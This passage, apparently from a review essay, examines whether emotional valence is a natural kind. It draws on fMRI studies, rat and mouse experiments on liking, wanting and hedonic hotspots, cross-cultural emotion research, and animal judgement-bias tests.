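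Adam Anderson, who had worked on the 2014 experiment, reviewed the evidence with Vladimir Miskovic in 2018 and described both general and sense-specific coding. In *From Architecture to Evolution* (Kryklywy, Ehlers and colleagues, 2020), Anderson and others developed the idea of sense-specific coding and argued that theories of emotion rely too heavily on vision. On the usual view, the senses deliver neutral information and central brain regions then evaluate it. For touch, however, the sorting of pleasant from unpleasant may begin in the skin, where different nerve fibres respond to gentle stroking and to damage. If so, some of what makes the warm bath pleasant happens long before any processing it could share with the win.

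### Valence and arousal, or positivity and negativity

Most studies choose one pair of dimensions in advance and never test the other. Mattek, Burr and colleagues (2020) analysed the same scans both ways in *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI*. They showed 26 people 72 faces, sentences and scenes in blocks that were positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. The ambiguous blocks distinguish the two models because they sit at zero with the neutral blocks on a single valence scale, but count as both positive and negative on two scales.

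In the analysis using valence and arousal, 733 voxels tracked arousal and only 33 tracked valence, all in one region of the right parietal lobe that other studies link to numbers and magnitudes. In the analysis using positivity and negativity, 225 voxels tracked positivity and 420 tracked negativity. The two analyses identified almost entirely different areas. In the right fusiform gyrus, part of the temporal lobe, areas that tracked negativity, arousal and positivity lay in that order from front to back.

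This result supports Cacioppo's model less strongly than it appears to, because it depends partly on thresholds. A region that responds only to positivity is also more active in positive than in negative blocks, so it should show some effect of valence. If it passes the threshold in one analysis and narrowly misses it in the other, the two models will seem to differ on where valence is when they differ mostly on how to describe it. Some of the regions are also small. The areas for negativity in the amygdala had 16 and 19 voxels, below the researchers' minimum of 20, but the researchers kept them because of the amygdala's importance in research on emotion.

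Still, the result counts against a simple version of Russell's view, which predicts that a single scale from bad to good should be the easiest thing to find. A study's conclusion can also depend heavily on its model. Mattek and colleagues would have concluded that the amygdala tracks arousal if they had modeled only valence and arousal, and that it tracks negativity if they had modeled only positivity and negativity.

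### Knowing that a picture is pleasant

You can know that a photograph of puppies is pleasant and feel nothing when you look at it. The psychologists Oksana Itkes and Assaf Kron distinguish semantic valence, which is stored knowledge about whether something is good or bad, from affective valence, which is the feeling itself. When they and their colleagues showed people the same pictures repeatedly, the feelings that people reported became weaker, but their knowledge of which pictures were pleasant hardly changed.

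In this report, valence means only the feeling of pleasantness or unpleasantness, and most imaging studies cannot distinguish that feeling from the knowledge that a stimulus is pleasant or unpleasant. The meta-analysis included studies in which people simply looked at emotional faces, so a smile counted as positive whether or not it made the viewer feel good. Mattek's participants saw every item twice in the scanner and rated it afterwards as "positive", "negative" or "no emotion". By then, many of them may have been reporting what kind of picture it was rather than how it made them feel.

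Chikazoe and colleagues did ask for people's own reactions, and it is hard to feel detached from a bitter liquid in one's mouth. But their strongest evidence, the match between tastes and pictures, could also reflect knowledge, because people would judge both a bitter drink and a picture of a wound to be bad. The location of the shared code adds to this worry. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* presents evidence that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where part of the code lies, organises people's knowledge of emotions as a kind of map. The ratings in that study formed something close to Russell's circle. If Russell was right in 1980 that people understand emotion words and their own feelings through the same mental structure, it may be hard to find a brain region that handles only one of them.

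*Neural correlates of up-regulating positive emotions in fMRI* found that activity in medial frontal and subcortical areas rose as people reported feeling better from one picture to the next, while activity in parts of the lateral frontal and parietal lobes and the left insula fell. The bipolarity hypothesis predicts this pattern, and because the activity changed with reported feeling, it is less likely to reflect knowledge alone. But participants were trying to strengthen their positive emotions, and researchers often associate the areas where activity fell with working memory and demanding tasks, so some of the change may reflect effort.

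### Mixed feelings

A scale from unpleasant to pleasant cannot represent a state that is both. In 2001 Jeff Larsen, Cacioppo and a colleague asked people how they felt after watching *Life Is Beautiful*, a comic film set partly in a concentration camp, and asked students how they felt on the day they graduated or moved out of their dormitories. On ordinary days most people felt either happy or sad, but on these occasions many said they felt both. In later experiments, people who won a gamble but could have won more also reported both good and bad feelings about the result.

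Reports of feeling good and bad at once fit Cacioppo's model, but they may come from people whose feelings switch quickly back and forth, as Arnold thought. Brain imaging based on blood oxygen can't easily distinguish the two, because the signal takes several seconds to respond and would blur a fast alternation into a blend.

Researchers often remove mixed feelings from the data before they look for them. Chikazoe's participants rated positivity and negativity on separate seven-point scales, and the two ratings had an average correlation of −0.53, so some pictures could have been rated both somewhat good and somewhat bad. The researchers then sorted the pictures into 13 levels of valence, the number produced by subtracting one rating from the other. If that is how they did it, a picture rated 4 on both scales would have the same valence as one rated 1 on both, although the first evoked mixed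 feelings and the second evoked little or no feeling. They did suggest that neurons for positive and negative valence lie close together so that a region can quickly compute a combined response to something both good and bad.

The ambiguous blocks in Mattek's experiment come closer to testing this, but an ambiguous item need not produce mixed feelings. Participants had to choose one label for each item, so an item counted as ambiguous when their choices were split. A surprised face might seem happy to half the participants and frightened to the other half, without anyone feeling both.

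### Which hypothesis gains

Bivalence in its strictest form, with separate regions for good and bad, has the least support of the three hypotheses. A milder form of Cacioppo's model, in which two populations of neurons share the same regions, gets some support from mixed feelings and from the positivity and negativity areas in Mattek's experiment. The regions do overlap, as the workspace hypothesis holds, but the patterns in them carry more information about valence than the meta-analysis could detect. Bipolarity also has some support, because the patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex change gradually from one extreme of valence to the other. The evidence doesn't yet favour one scale over two mingled systems.

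It is even weaker evidence on whether pleasures have something in common, because most pattern studies compare pleasant with unpleasant things. A program could tell these apart by detecting displeasure alone and treating everything else as pleasant. This is a real possibility with Chikazoe's tastes, since probably only the sweet one was clearly pleasant. Savalia, Martin and colleagues write in *Whole brain decoding of common and type-specific positive affect* (2025) that recent work has found that the brain represents negative experiences both in a common form and in forms specific to each type, but that nobody knows whether it does the same for positive ones. They scanned 53 adults to find out.

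A strong test would make the same people feel several pleasures, such as warmth on the skin, a sweet drink, music and winning a game, and compare each with an experience that is equally arousing but not pleasant. Kim, Shinkareva and Wedell controlled arousal while comparing videos and music in *Representations of modality-general valence for videos and music derived from fMRI data*. Researchers would train a program to recognise three of the pleasures from brain activity and test it on the fourth. They would then repeat the music until people no longer enjoyed it but still knew that it was cheerful. If the program recognised the new pleasure and its signal faded along with the enjoyment, there would be good evidence that pleasures share a felt property with a neural basis. To test whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings lie on a single scale, researchers could add a bittersweet experience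 and see whether its pattern resembled a neutral one or contained both the pleasant and the unpleasant patterns.

We would learn more from this experiment if it succeeded than if it failed. The program might fail to recognise the fourth pleasure because the pleasures have nothing in common in the brain, or because the neurons they share are too few and too scattered for a scanner to detect.

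## What animal experiments show about shared circuits for pleasure

In animals, researchers can record from single neurons, inject a drug into a tiny part of the brain or switch on chosen neurons with light, whereas brain scanners pool the signals of many neurons. If positive valence is one thing, the same signal should occur in every pleasure, and changing it should change every pleasure. Blocking that signal in a rat, for example, should spoil its enjoyment of sugar, play and mating. If there are several kinds of pleasure, researchers should be able to remove one and leave the others intact.

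Mohanta and Tye (2025), in *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, describe a similar contrast between two ways the brain could be wired. In valence coding, signals from different senses converge on cells that register only whether something is good or bad, so chocolate milk and the smell of a female have similar effects. In a system of "labeled lines", each stimulus has its own channel to a response, and no cell needs to register goodness in general. A neuron that responds to sugar but not to bitter quinine could belong to either system, since it may only be detecting sweetness. To count as a valence neuron, it must also respond more similarly to sugar and the smell of a female than to sugar and the smell of a predator.

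### Measuring liking and wanting

Researchers judge how much a rat likes a taste by filming its face. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) explain in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that on their first day of life, babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and make a disgusted face at a bitter one, and that apes, monkeys, rats and mice react in similar ways. In a typical test, researchers run a weak sugar solution into a rat's mouth through a tube for a minute, then go through the video frame by frame. They count rhythmic tongue movements, sideways licks and paw licking as liking, and gapes, head shakes and chin rubs as disgust. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the sugar, so the score should not depend on how hard the rat would work for it.

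These reactions change with hunger and learned aversions, so they do not depend on sweetness alone. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the front of the brain, also respond according to the body's needs. According to the review *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, they normally fire strongly when a rat tastes sugar but not very salty water. After a drug depletes the rat's salt, they fire for the salty water as they do for sugar.

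Researchers measure wanting by what an animal does to get a reward, such as how much it eats, how fast it runs to food, or how much harder it works in response to a cue previously paired with sugar. Animals usually want what they like, so experiments are informative when one changes without the other.

### Changing one without the other

Several findings count against the once-leading view that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. Roy Wise suggested in 1980 that dopamine connections turn sensory signals into felt pleasure, but he later withdrew the hypothesis. When Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed dopamine neurons in rats, leaving about 1 per cent of the normal dopamine level, the rats' liking reactions to sugar did not change. People with Parkinson's disease, who have also lost much of their dopamine, still rate sweet tastes as pleasant as other people do. Drugs that suppress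 dopamine can reduce how much people say they want cocaine without reducing how much pleasure they say it gives.

Raising dopamine increases wanting but, like lowering it, has little effect on liking. Mutant mice with extra dopamine run faster towards a sweet reward but show no more liking when they taste it. Rats with extra dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, work harder for sugar when they notice a cue for it, without liking the sugar more than before. Cues can become attractive in their own right, more strongly for some animals than for others. Some people who take high doses of dopamine-like drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble or shop compulsively, yet they typically do not report intense pleasure.

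Electrical stimulation of the brain gives a similar result. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to stimulate certain sites in their own brains, and Olds called these sites "pleasure centers". In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated one of them, the lateral hypothalamus, and rats ate at least four times as much as usual. The stimulation did not increase their liking reactions to sugar, and if anything they gaped and shook their heads more, as they would at something bitter. This weakens Panksepp's inference that rats press a lever for stimulation because it feels good, since a rat may press for more of something it does not enjoy. Near the end of his career, Olds wrote that nobody had established whether all rewards have a common denominator.

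But liking reactions measure only how the rat responds to a taste. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that an electrode could still produce its own pleasure without making sugar taste better. They also have to explain why cocaine, which raises dopamine, feels so good, and they offer two possibilities. Cocaine may cause the brain to release its own opioids, chemicals that morphine imitates and that do increase liking. Or it may make everything seem attractive, and people may mistake this eagerness for pleasure.

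The second explanation is hard to accept because, if a person's eagerness feels good, it's unclear what the mistake would be. Panksepp could say that the exhilaration of SEEKING is another kind of pleasure, one that a rat's facial reactions to sugar do not show.

### Hotspots

Opioids increase liking only in certain parts of the brain. About 1 of the nearly 10 cubic millimetres of a rat's nucleus accumbens, in the upper front of a region called the medial shell, is what Berridge calls a hedonic hotspot. Activating opioid receptors there with a drug at least doubles the number of liking reactions to sugar. In a "coldspot" towards the back of the shell, the same drug cuts the number by about half.

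*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever in the medial shell they received the drug. A rat given the drug in its coldspot therefore eats much more while showing fewer signs of enjoying sugar. This is probably the clearest separation of eating from enjoyment, because one chemical at one site has opposite effects on them.

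The ventral pallidum has a hotspot of similar size near its rear, where opioids more than double liking reactions. It is also the only known site where damage abolishes liking for sweetness, after which rats gape at sugar as if it were bitter. Damage to the accumbens hotspot does not have this effect, so that hotspot can increase pleasure but is not necessary for it.

The two hotspots seem to work as a unit. Stimulating one activates the other, and blocking opioids in either stops stimulation of the other from increasing liking. Endocannabinoids also seem to need opioid signalling to increase liking. In *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, anandamide, a substance the brain makes that resembles the active ingredient of cannabis, raised the number of liking reactions by an average of 28 per cent. Adding naloxone,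 which blocks opioid receptors, removed the increase.

The newest hotspot is in the olfactory tubercle, a neighbour of the accumbens that receives signals about smell. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected three drugs into its inner front part in 13 rats. Liking reactions to sugar rose to 173 per cent of the control level with an opioid drug, 183 per cent with orexin (a brain chemical that also increases liking at other hotspots) and 198 per cent with muscimol, which imitates the inhibitory chemical GABA. In the outer part, the opioid drug lowered these reactions to 61 per cent. The drugs had no such effect before sugar reached the mouth, so the hotspot seems to amplify pleasure rather than create it.

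Murata and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active, in other parts of the brain. They found more of it in the ventral pallidum and orbitofrontal hotspots and took this as a sign of one connected network. But they compared 22 regions, and after they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the increase in the ventral tegmental area was significant. That area supplies the accumbens with dopamine, so the best-supported link they found was to a system for wanting. The earlier experiments, in which blocking one hotspot disabled another, are better evidence of a single network.

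People with brain damage provide some evidence about which parts of the network are necessary for pleasure. Prefrontal lobotomies damaged or disconnected part of the orbitofrontal cortex, where Chikazoe and colleagues found a code for pleasantness shared by pictures and tastes, yet most patients still seemed to enjoy things. One patient who had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, the front of the insula, the amygdala and more still reported "a strong feeling of happiness" while playing games with researchers. The orbitofrontal code may therefore represent how pleasant things are without producing the pleasure.

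### Whether the hotspots serve other pleasures

All the liking results above come from sweet tastes, and pleasures such as a warm bath or a game produce no equivalent of the rat's licking. Berridge and Kringelbach argue that findings about food probably extend to other pleasures, because brain imaging shows that music, sex, drugs and friends activate much the same regions. But they accept that researchers using finer methods may find circuits that serve only one type of reward.

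Some evidence comes from outside taste. Rats come to prefer a place where they received opioids in the accumbens hotspot, but not one where they received them elsewhere in the medial shell. Since opioids injected at any of these sites make rats eat more, the preference seems to follow liking more closely than appetite. Rats will also give themselves addictive drugs through a tube into the inner front part of the olfactory tubercle, where the new hotspot lies. However, that could reflect wanting rather than liking, and both results come from drugs injected straight into the brain, not from ordinary pleasures such as company.

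The calls rats make when tickled offer a better test. Researchers could destroy the ventral pallidum hotspot and see whether the rats call less. If rats that gaped at sugar after the damage still called as often as before, the pleasures of sweetness and play would depend on different mechanisms. If the calls disappeared too, and the rats could still call in other situations, that would be good evidence for a shared mechanism.

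### The same site for appetite and dread

The accumbens can also produce fear. Berridge and his colleagues injected a drug that blocks the effects of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical, at points along the medial shell. Injections at the front made rats eat more than twice as much as usual. Injections further back made them eat less and become frightened. Normally tame rats gave distress calls, leapt away when a person reached for them and tried to bite the hand. Left alone, they made burying movements towards the shiny corners of the cage, as ground squirrels do towards a rattlesnake. Injections in between could make a rat both eat more and act frightened within the same hour. Berridge and Kringelbach compare the shell to a piano keyboard, since the mixture of appetite and fear changes gradually from front to back.

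The layout of appetite and fear zones in the nucleus accumbens shell also changes with the surroundings. *Emotional environments retune the valence of appetitive versus fearful functions* (Reynolds and Berridge, 2008) compared an ordinary laboratory with two other rooms, a quiet, dark home room that smelled of other rats and a room with bright lights and loud rock music. In the laboratory, about half the shell produced appetite and half produced fear. In the home room, the appetite zone spread into the back half. In the bright, noisy room, the fear zones filled about 90 per cent of the shell. At many points in the middle of the shell, injecting the same drug made a rat eat in one room and react with fear in another.

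Richard and Berridge (2011), in *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine/Glutamate Interaction Switches Modes to Generate Desire versus Dread*, found that the drug increases eating only if one type of dopamine receptor, D1, is active at the site. It causes fear only if D1 and a second type, D2, are active together. This partly explains how the same drug can produce either effect. Dopamine thus contributes to dread as well as desire, which is another reason not to treat it as a pleasure signal.

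Berridge (2019), in *Affective valence in the brain*, asks whether the brain handles valence through modules or modes. A module is a region, pathway or neuron with one permanent job, such as producing positive valence. On the modes view, the same piece of brain can work in several modes, and its valence depends on its current state. This view is close to the affective workspace hypothesis, but the accumbens experiments add evidence that imaging cannot provide, because researchers change what a particular site does and observe the result.

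But they show this for appetite and fear, which differ from liking and disgust. The glutamate blocker increases eating without increasing liking reactions to sugar. Muscimol changes liking and disgust, but those effects stay much the same when the surroundings change. Pleasure may therefore be more tied to particular sites than motivation is. The chemical state of a site still matters, because in the accumbens hotspot both opioids and dopamine make rats want food more, but only opioids make them like it more.

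### Reward and punishment cells in the amygdala

The best candidates for fixed valence cells are in the basolateral amygdala, which helps animals learn which cues predict good and bad outcomes. Many of its neurons respond differently to reward and punishment, and their effects often depend on where they send their signals. Stimulating the connections to the nucleus accumbens can make animals seek rewards, while stimulating those to the central amygdala or the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, another area involved in fear, can make them act afraid. In a neighbouring part of the amygdala, *The higher order auditory cortex* found that fewer neurons were active in both a pleasant and a frightening episode than in two pleasant or two frightening episodes.

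A neuron's response to a cue can change when the cue's meaning changes. Zhang and Li (2018), in *Population coding of valence in the basolateral amygdala*, recorded activity as animals learned which cues predicted reward and which predicted punishment. The response to each cue came to resemble the response to the outcome it predicted. When the researchers swapped the outcomes, each cue began to activate the group of cells for the opposite valence, while the valence each group represented stayed the same. This shift predicted when the animals would change their behaviour. In the olfactory cortex, how stably a neuron encodes valence may depend on where it sends its signals. *Projection-specific Routing of Odor Information in the Olfactory Cortex* followed the same neurons over three training sessions and found that those projecting to the prefrontal cortex encoded valence more stably than those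 projecting back towards the nose.

A preprint by Amaya, He and colleagues (2026), *Basolateral amygdala neurons await oscillatory recruitment into valence-relevant ensembles*, suggests how fixed cells and changeable modes could be compatible. They used light to drive inhibitory neurons in the amygdala at 4 or 8 pulses per second. Other researchers had linked the slower rhythm to fear and the faster one to safety. Of 275 neurons in six mice, 35 responded mainly to the slower rhythm, 72 mainly to the faster one and 70 to both. The mice had not yet learned anything in the experiment, so the cells seem to have had these preferences already.

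In other mice, learning to fear a place activated more of the cells that project to the bed nucleus, and learning that the place was now safe activated more of the cells that project to the accumbens. Later, driving the rhythm that matched an experience reactivated more of the cells involved in it than driving the mismatched rhythm did. On this account, individual cells have lasting preferences, and the region's rhythm determines which of them take part. But the positive experience in these experiments was losing a fear, and the relief a mouse may feel when a shock doesn't come need not involve the same cells as its enjoyment of food.

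Much of the work on reward cells has the same gap. If a group of neurons responds to a drink and to every cue that predicts it, the group may represent that drink rather than goodness in general. For unpleasant states, *Similar Neural Activity during Fear and Disgust in the Rat Basolateral Amygdala* made a more suitable comparison, between a cue that rats had learned to fear and a liquid that disgusted them. As the title indicates, neurons responded similarly to both. The equivalent for pleasure would compare sugar with play or a mate.

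Kong, Ancell and colleagues (2025) studied one type of neuron in *Valence and salience encoding in the central amygdala*. Most of these cells responded selectively by valence, according to *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease*. *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters* (Hagihara and Lüthi, 2024) describes two small clusters of cells that respond in opposite ways to good and bad things and inhibit each other. Separate cells for good and bad could behave much like the single scale that Russell proposed, because activity in one group would reduce activity in the other.

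Other areas produce approach and avoidance without a general valence code. Mohanta and Tye describe six experiments in which Biane and colleagues recorded from the ventral hippocampus, an area involved in anxiety. The neurons responded differently to different stimuli, but their responses did not group the stimuli into good and bad, even after the researchers made the animals dislike a taste. In the cortical amygdala, stimulating neurons makes animals approach or avoid things, yet each odour has its own representation. Mohanta and Tye suspect that most of the brain's valence processing works like this and that true valence neurons are uncommon.

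### One mechanism, several or a divided one

The firmest conclusion is that liking and wanting are distinct parts of reward. They depend on partly different brain chemicals and sites, and experimenters can change either without the other. This creates a problem for Carruthers's argument that people can choose between a film and a meal only by comparing how pleasant each seems. If wanting can rise while liking falls, choices need not follow expected pleasure, so the ability to choose is weaker evidence that the pleasures of films and meals lie on a common scale.

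The division also bears on formulas that identify valence with reward prediction error. Many researchers think dopamine neurons signal such errors. If they do, the formulas are hard to reconcile with the finding that rats with about 1 per cent of their normal dopamine still like sugar. A defender could say that the error relevant to pleasure occurs elsewhere, perhaps in the opioid hotspots, but would need evidence for that.

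So far, the evidence that liking depends on one mechanism is good only for sweet taste. Hotspots in different brain structures activate and depend on one another, which is the sort of causal link that Boyd's account of natural kinds requires. The results leave open whether play, warmth and company act on the same hotspots or on different ones. The amygdala evidence is compatible with either, since the reward cells there might respond to all rewards or only to the few that experimenters use.

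One intermediate view is that separate circuits evaluate different things and the brain later combines their results. *Multiple scales of valence processing in the brain* (2019) proposes that the brain compresses affective experiences so that they can be arranged by valence and arousal. Pleasures could then arise in different ways and still share a felt dimension, but animal experiments have not yet identified where in the brain this compression would occur.

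### Whether the animals feel anything

LeDoux would object that a rat can lick its lips at sugar without feeling anything. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that demanding proof of the rat's feelings is a double standard, because nobody has proof of what another adult feels either. Language isn't a reliable guide to feeling, since people often invent explanations for their own choices and a computer program can talk movingly about a sunset.

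Berridge is right that certainty is too high a standard, but his own evidence gives some support to LeDoux's doubt. As in the experiment Russell cited on unnoticed stimuli, thirsty people drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces they had not consciously seen, and less after angry ones, but their mood ratings did not change. Berridge concludes that affective reactions can occur without a conscious feeling. If that is true of people, a rat's reaction does not show that it feels pleasure. Rats still react positively to sweet tastes even after surgeons disconnect the forebrain, including its hotspots, from the brainstem that controls the face.

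Rats' liking reactions vary with the same things as people's reports of pleasure. Losing dopamine leaves both largely unchanged, and eating one's fill lowers both. Activity in part of the human orbitofrontal cortex falls as people find a food less pleasant, and activity changes comparably in rats' nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum. Liking reactions are therefore a reasonable way to study processes that probably contribute to felt pleasure in people, whether or not rats feel pleasure. The evidence is weakest for the human brain, because the positions of the accumbens and pallidum hotspots in people are extrapolated from rats.

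## Whether the valence dimension is universal across cultures and species

If valence is a natural kind that humans inherited from other animals, people in every culture should have it, and so should many other species. But finding it everywhere would not prove that it is a natural kind, because a distinction can be universal without being natural. For example, every human society and every animal that eats distinguishes food from other things, but foods have no common chemical nature, and the eucalyptus leaves that feed a koala would poison a person.

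Any creature that moves has to treat some things as good for it and others as bad, so valence could be universal even if a different mechanism produced it in each case. Evidence that valence was absent somewhere would therefore be more informative than evidence that it was widespread. If some group of people did not distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings, it would be hard to maintain Russell's view that everyone always has some core affect.

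### Emotion words across languages

Russell first found his circle of feeling words among English-speaking students. In 1983 he repeated the work with native speakers of Gujarati, Croatian, Japanese and Cantonese, using translations of his 28 words, and he and his colleagues later added Estonian, Greek and Polish. The words formed a rough circle with the same two axes in each language.

Part of this agreement may come from translation. Someone who looks for the Japanese equivalent of "delighted" will choose a word that is about as pleasant and lively, so the translated list is likely to keep the English arrangement. The pleasure axis may also have little to do with feelings. Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people in more than twenty language communities to rate 100 everyday nouns, and the ratings differed most along a dimension from good to bad. People seem to judge almost everything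 this way, so we would expect them to judge words for feelings the same way.

Jackson, Watts and colleagues, in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), based much of their analysis on which concepts share a word, rather than on questionnaires. Persian uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, uses *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Linguists call this colexification, and it often arises because speakers find two concepts similar. Jackson and colleagues collected these overlaps for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they drew a network linking concepts that share a word, then used a computer program to divide it into groups of closely linked concepts.

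The way emotion concepts group together differed a great deal between language families. In Tai-Kadai languages anxiety was close to fear, but in Austroasiatic languages it was closer to grief and regret. On a scale where 0 means that two families agree no more than chance and 1 means that they agree completely, families scored 0.09 on average for emotions and 0.35 for colours. Families that lived closer together grouped emotions somewhat more similarly, probably because of shared ancestry and contact.

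Jackson and colleagues then asked what the concepts in each group had in common. They had 200 people online rate each concept on six dimensions: valence, activation, dominance, certainty, sociality, and approach or avoidance. They then measured how much worse the ratings predicted a concept's group when they left out one dimension. Leaving out valence worsened the predictions most in 13 of the 19 language families they could analyse, and leaving out activation worsened them most in the other 6. The other four dimensions mattered far less. Pleasant and unpleasant concepts seldom shared a group, though some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

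This is probably the best evidence that valence shapes emotion words around the world, since speakers of these languages weren't choosing their words for a psychology study. But the pleasantness ratings for every language came from one sample of online raters, even though pity may be more pleasant for Austronesian speakers than for English speakers. The analysis also compared each group of emotions with neutral words such as "ordinary" and "indifferent". This may have favored a result for activation, because most emotions are more activated than indifference. It favors a result for valence only if the concepts in a group mostly fall on the same side of neutral, so the valence result is more convincing.

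Jackson and colleagues link both dimensions to systems that keep the body in balance, and suggest that all humans share them. The word data fit this explanation and Osgood's equally well. If people everywhere judge things as good or bad for themselves, they will rarely use one word for joy and grief, whatever happens in their bodies.

### Music in the United States and China

Evidence about feelings themselves gives less support to the idea that valence is universal. For *What music makes us feel* (2020), Cowen, Fang and colleagues played 2,168 musical excerpts to 1,591 people in the United States and 1,258 in China. Some listeners picked out specific feelings, such as "angry" or "dreamy", and others rated broad features, including valence and arousal. The researchers found 13 kinds of feeling in both countries. Judgements of specific feelings such as "triumphant" were more consistent between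 the two countries than ratings of valence and arousal. According to SciTechDaily, Cowen explained that people from different cultures may agree that a song is angry but disagree about whether that feeling is good.

Cowen and colleagues took this as evidence against theories that feelings are built from valence and arousal. If listeners arrived at "angry" by combining displeasure with high arousal, two countries that agree on the anger should agree at least as well on the displeasure. Constructionists can reply that "angry" may describe the song rather than the listener. Both groups would then choose the same specific words because they know what such music usually expresses. But constructionists who reply this way must accept that people's judgements of a song's character don't depend on how pleasant they find it.

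Cultures vary in what people find pleasant, but the result doesn't show that either country lacks the valence dimension. A listener who enjoys an angry song and one who can't bear it both have feelings that fall on a scale from pleasant to unpleasant.

How much it varies is also uncertain. *Bodily maps of musical sensations across cultures* (2024) found that Western and East Asian listeners rated music very similarly. When they marked where in the body they felt the music, their maps also matched closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91. The songs fell into clear types, such as sad, scary or danceable, which may have left less room for disagreement. Both projects compared people from industrial societies who had probably heard much of the same music. One researcher told Scientific American that nobody knows how Cowen's findings would extend to other cultures and forms of music.

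### Small-scale societies

Fieldwork helps because it reaches people who have had little contact with Western films and songs. Josh McDermott and colleagues played chords to the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Americans find dissonant chords less pleasant than consonant ones, but the Tsimane' rated them as equally pleasant. They rated laughter as more pleasant than gasps, as Americans do, so they understood the question and used the scale in a familiar way.

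Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues played Himba listeners in north-western Namibia recordings of Westerners expressing emotions without words. When the listeners described the sounds freely, they seldom used the expected emotion terms, but their answers reflected whether a sound was positive or negative. When they had to choose which of two sounds matched an emotion, they beat chance only if the sounds differed in valence. This suggests that people recognise valence across cultures more easily than anger or fear, as constructionists would expect.

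Disa Sauter and colleagues had reached a different conclusion with the Himba in 2010. Himba and English listeners recognised one another's sounds of anger, fear, disgust, sadness, surprise and amusement. Differences in method may explain much of the conflict. Jackson and colleagues point out that studies have found universal recognition when they train participants first or limit them to a few answers, and more variety when they impose fewer constraints.

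Sauter's findings are harder to reconcile with the unity of pleasure. Listeners in each of the two cultures mostly failed to recognise the other's sounds for triumph, relief and sensual pleasure, though they did recognise amusement. If all pleasures had one inherited expression, listeners should have recognised the other sounds too. But pleasures can feel alike even if people express them with different sounds, and these experiments test the valence that people assign to sounds, not what they feel.

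### Which pleasures people seek, and how often feelings mix

Cultures also differ in which pleasant feelings people want. Jeanne Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung asked students how they would ideally like to feel. European Americans valued excitement more than Hong Kong Chinese students did, and the Hong Kong students valued calm more. Russell's model can accommodate this easily, because excitement and calm are equally pleasant on his circle and differ only in arousal. But a questionnaire that measures happiness mainly by enthusiasm would probably underrate the happiness of people who prefer calm.

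Mixed feelings are harder to place on a single scale. Several studies had found that reports of pleasant and unpleasant feelings are less strongly opposed in East Asia than in the United States. Yuri Miyamoto, Yukiko Uchida and Phoebe Ellsworth then collected situations in which Japanese and American people said they had felt mixed emotions, and presented these to new groups in both countries. The Japanese group reported more mixed feelings than the American group about mostly pleasant situations, but the two groups did not differ on unpleasant or evenly mixed ones.

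One explanation is that a Japanese student who wins a prize thinks more than an American would about the friend who lost, and so feels bad as well as good. Another is that Japanese people notice or admit mixed feelings that Americans overlook. If the difference is in reporting, the high correlations that Russell and Barrett found between opposite feelings may partly reflect an American habit of calling an occasion either good or bad. If the feelings themselves differ, then how often pleasure excludes displeasure depends on how people think about events. That fits two systems that usually inhibit each other better than one scale, though someone who denies that feelings ever truly mix could still say that the Japanese students alternate more between pleasure and displeasure.

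### The judgement-bias test

Animals cannot rate words, so researchers need another way to place them on Russell's map. In 2010 the animal welfare scientists Michael Mendl, Oliver Burman and Elizabeth Paul proposed using the animal's experiences. One diagonal of their map concerns rewards and runs from excitement, when the animal is gaining them, to a state like depression, when it has lost them. The other concerns threats and runs from anxiety to calm. An animal's mood summarises its recent experience, much as happiness in Rutledge's equation is a running total of wins and losses.

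This framework assigns valence a function, which *Pavlovian influences on learning differ between rats and mice* explains. An animal that has recently met a lot of danger is probably somewhere dangerous, so it should expect more danger and act cautiously when it can't tell what is about to happen. The same logic applies to any animal, so researchers expect this pattern across species. Consistent with this, people who report bad moods interpret ambiguous events more pessimistically.

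In 2004, Harding, Paul and Mendl developed a test based on the idea, using rats and musical tones. *Cognitive Bias in Zoo Animals* describes a simpler version with a dog.

1. The researcher repeatedly places a full bowl on one side of a room and an empty bowl on the other. Eventually the dog runs quickly to the first place and slowly to the second.
2. Some animals receive a treatment that should improve or worsen their mood, such as a more interesting home or a stressful experience.
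3. The researcher places a bowl between the two familiar positions, usually with no food in it.
4. A dog that runs quickly to the new position seems to expect food. Researchers call this response optimistic and a slow one pessimistic, without assuming that the dog feels hopeful or gloomy.

*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. Animals in better conditions were more optimistic, but the average difference was only 0.20 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37). If the responses are normally distributed, a typical animal in better conditions was more optimistic than about 58 per cent of those in worse conditions. The difference was 0.25 for the cue halfway between the trained positive and negative cues and close to zero for the positive cue, as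 expected if mood matters most when the animal is unsure.

The results varied widely, and most studies did not report whether the observers knew which treatment each animal had received. Lagisz and colleagues found no sign of publication bias. Nearly half of the studies used rats, cattle or pigs, and most of the other species appeared in only one. The average is therefore much better evidence about farm and laboratory mammals than about animals in general.

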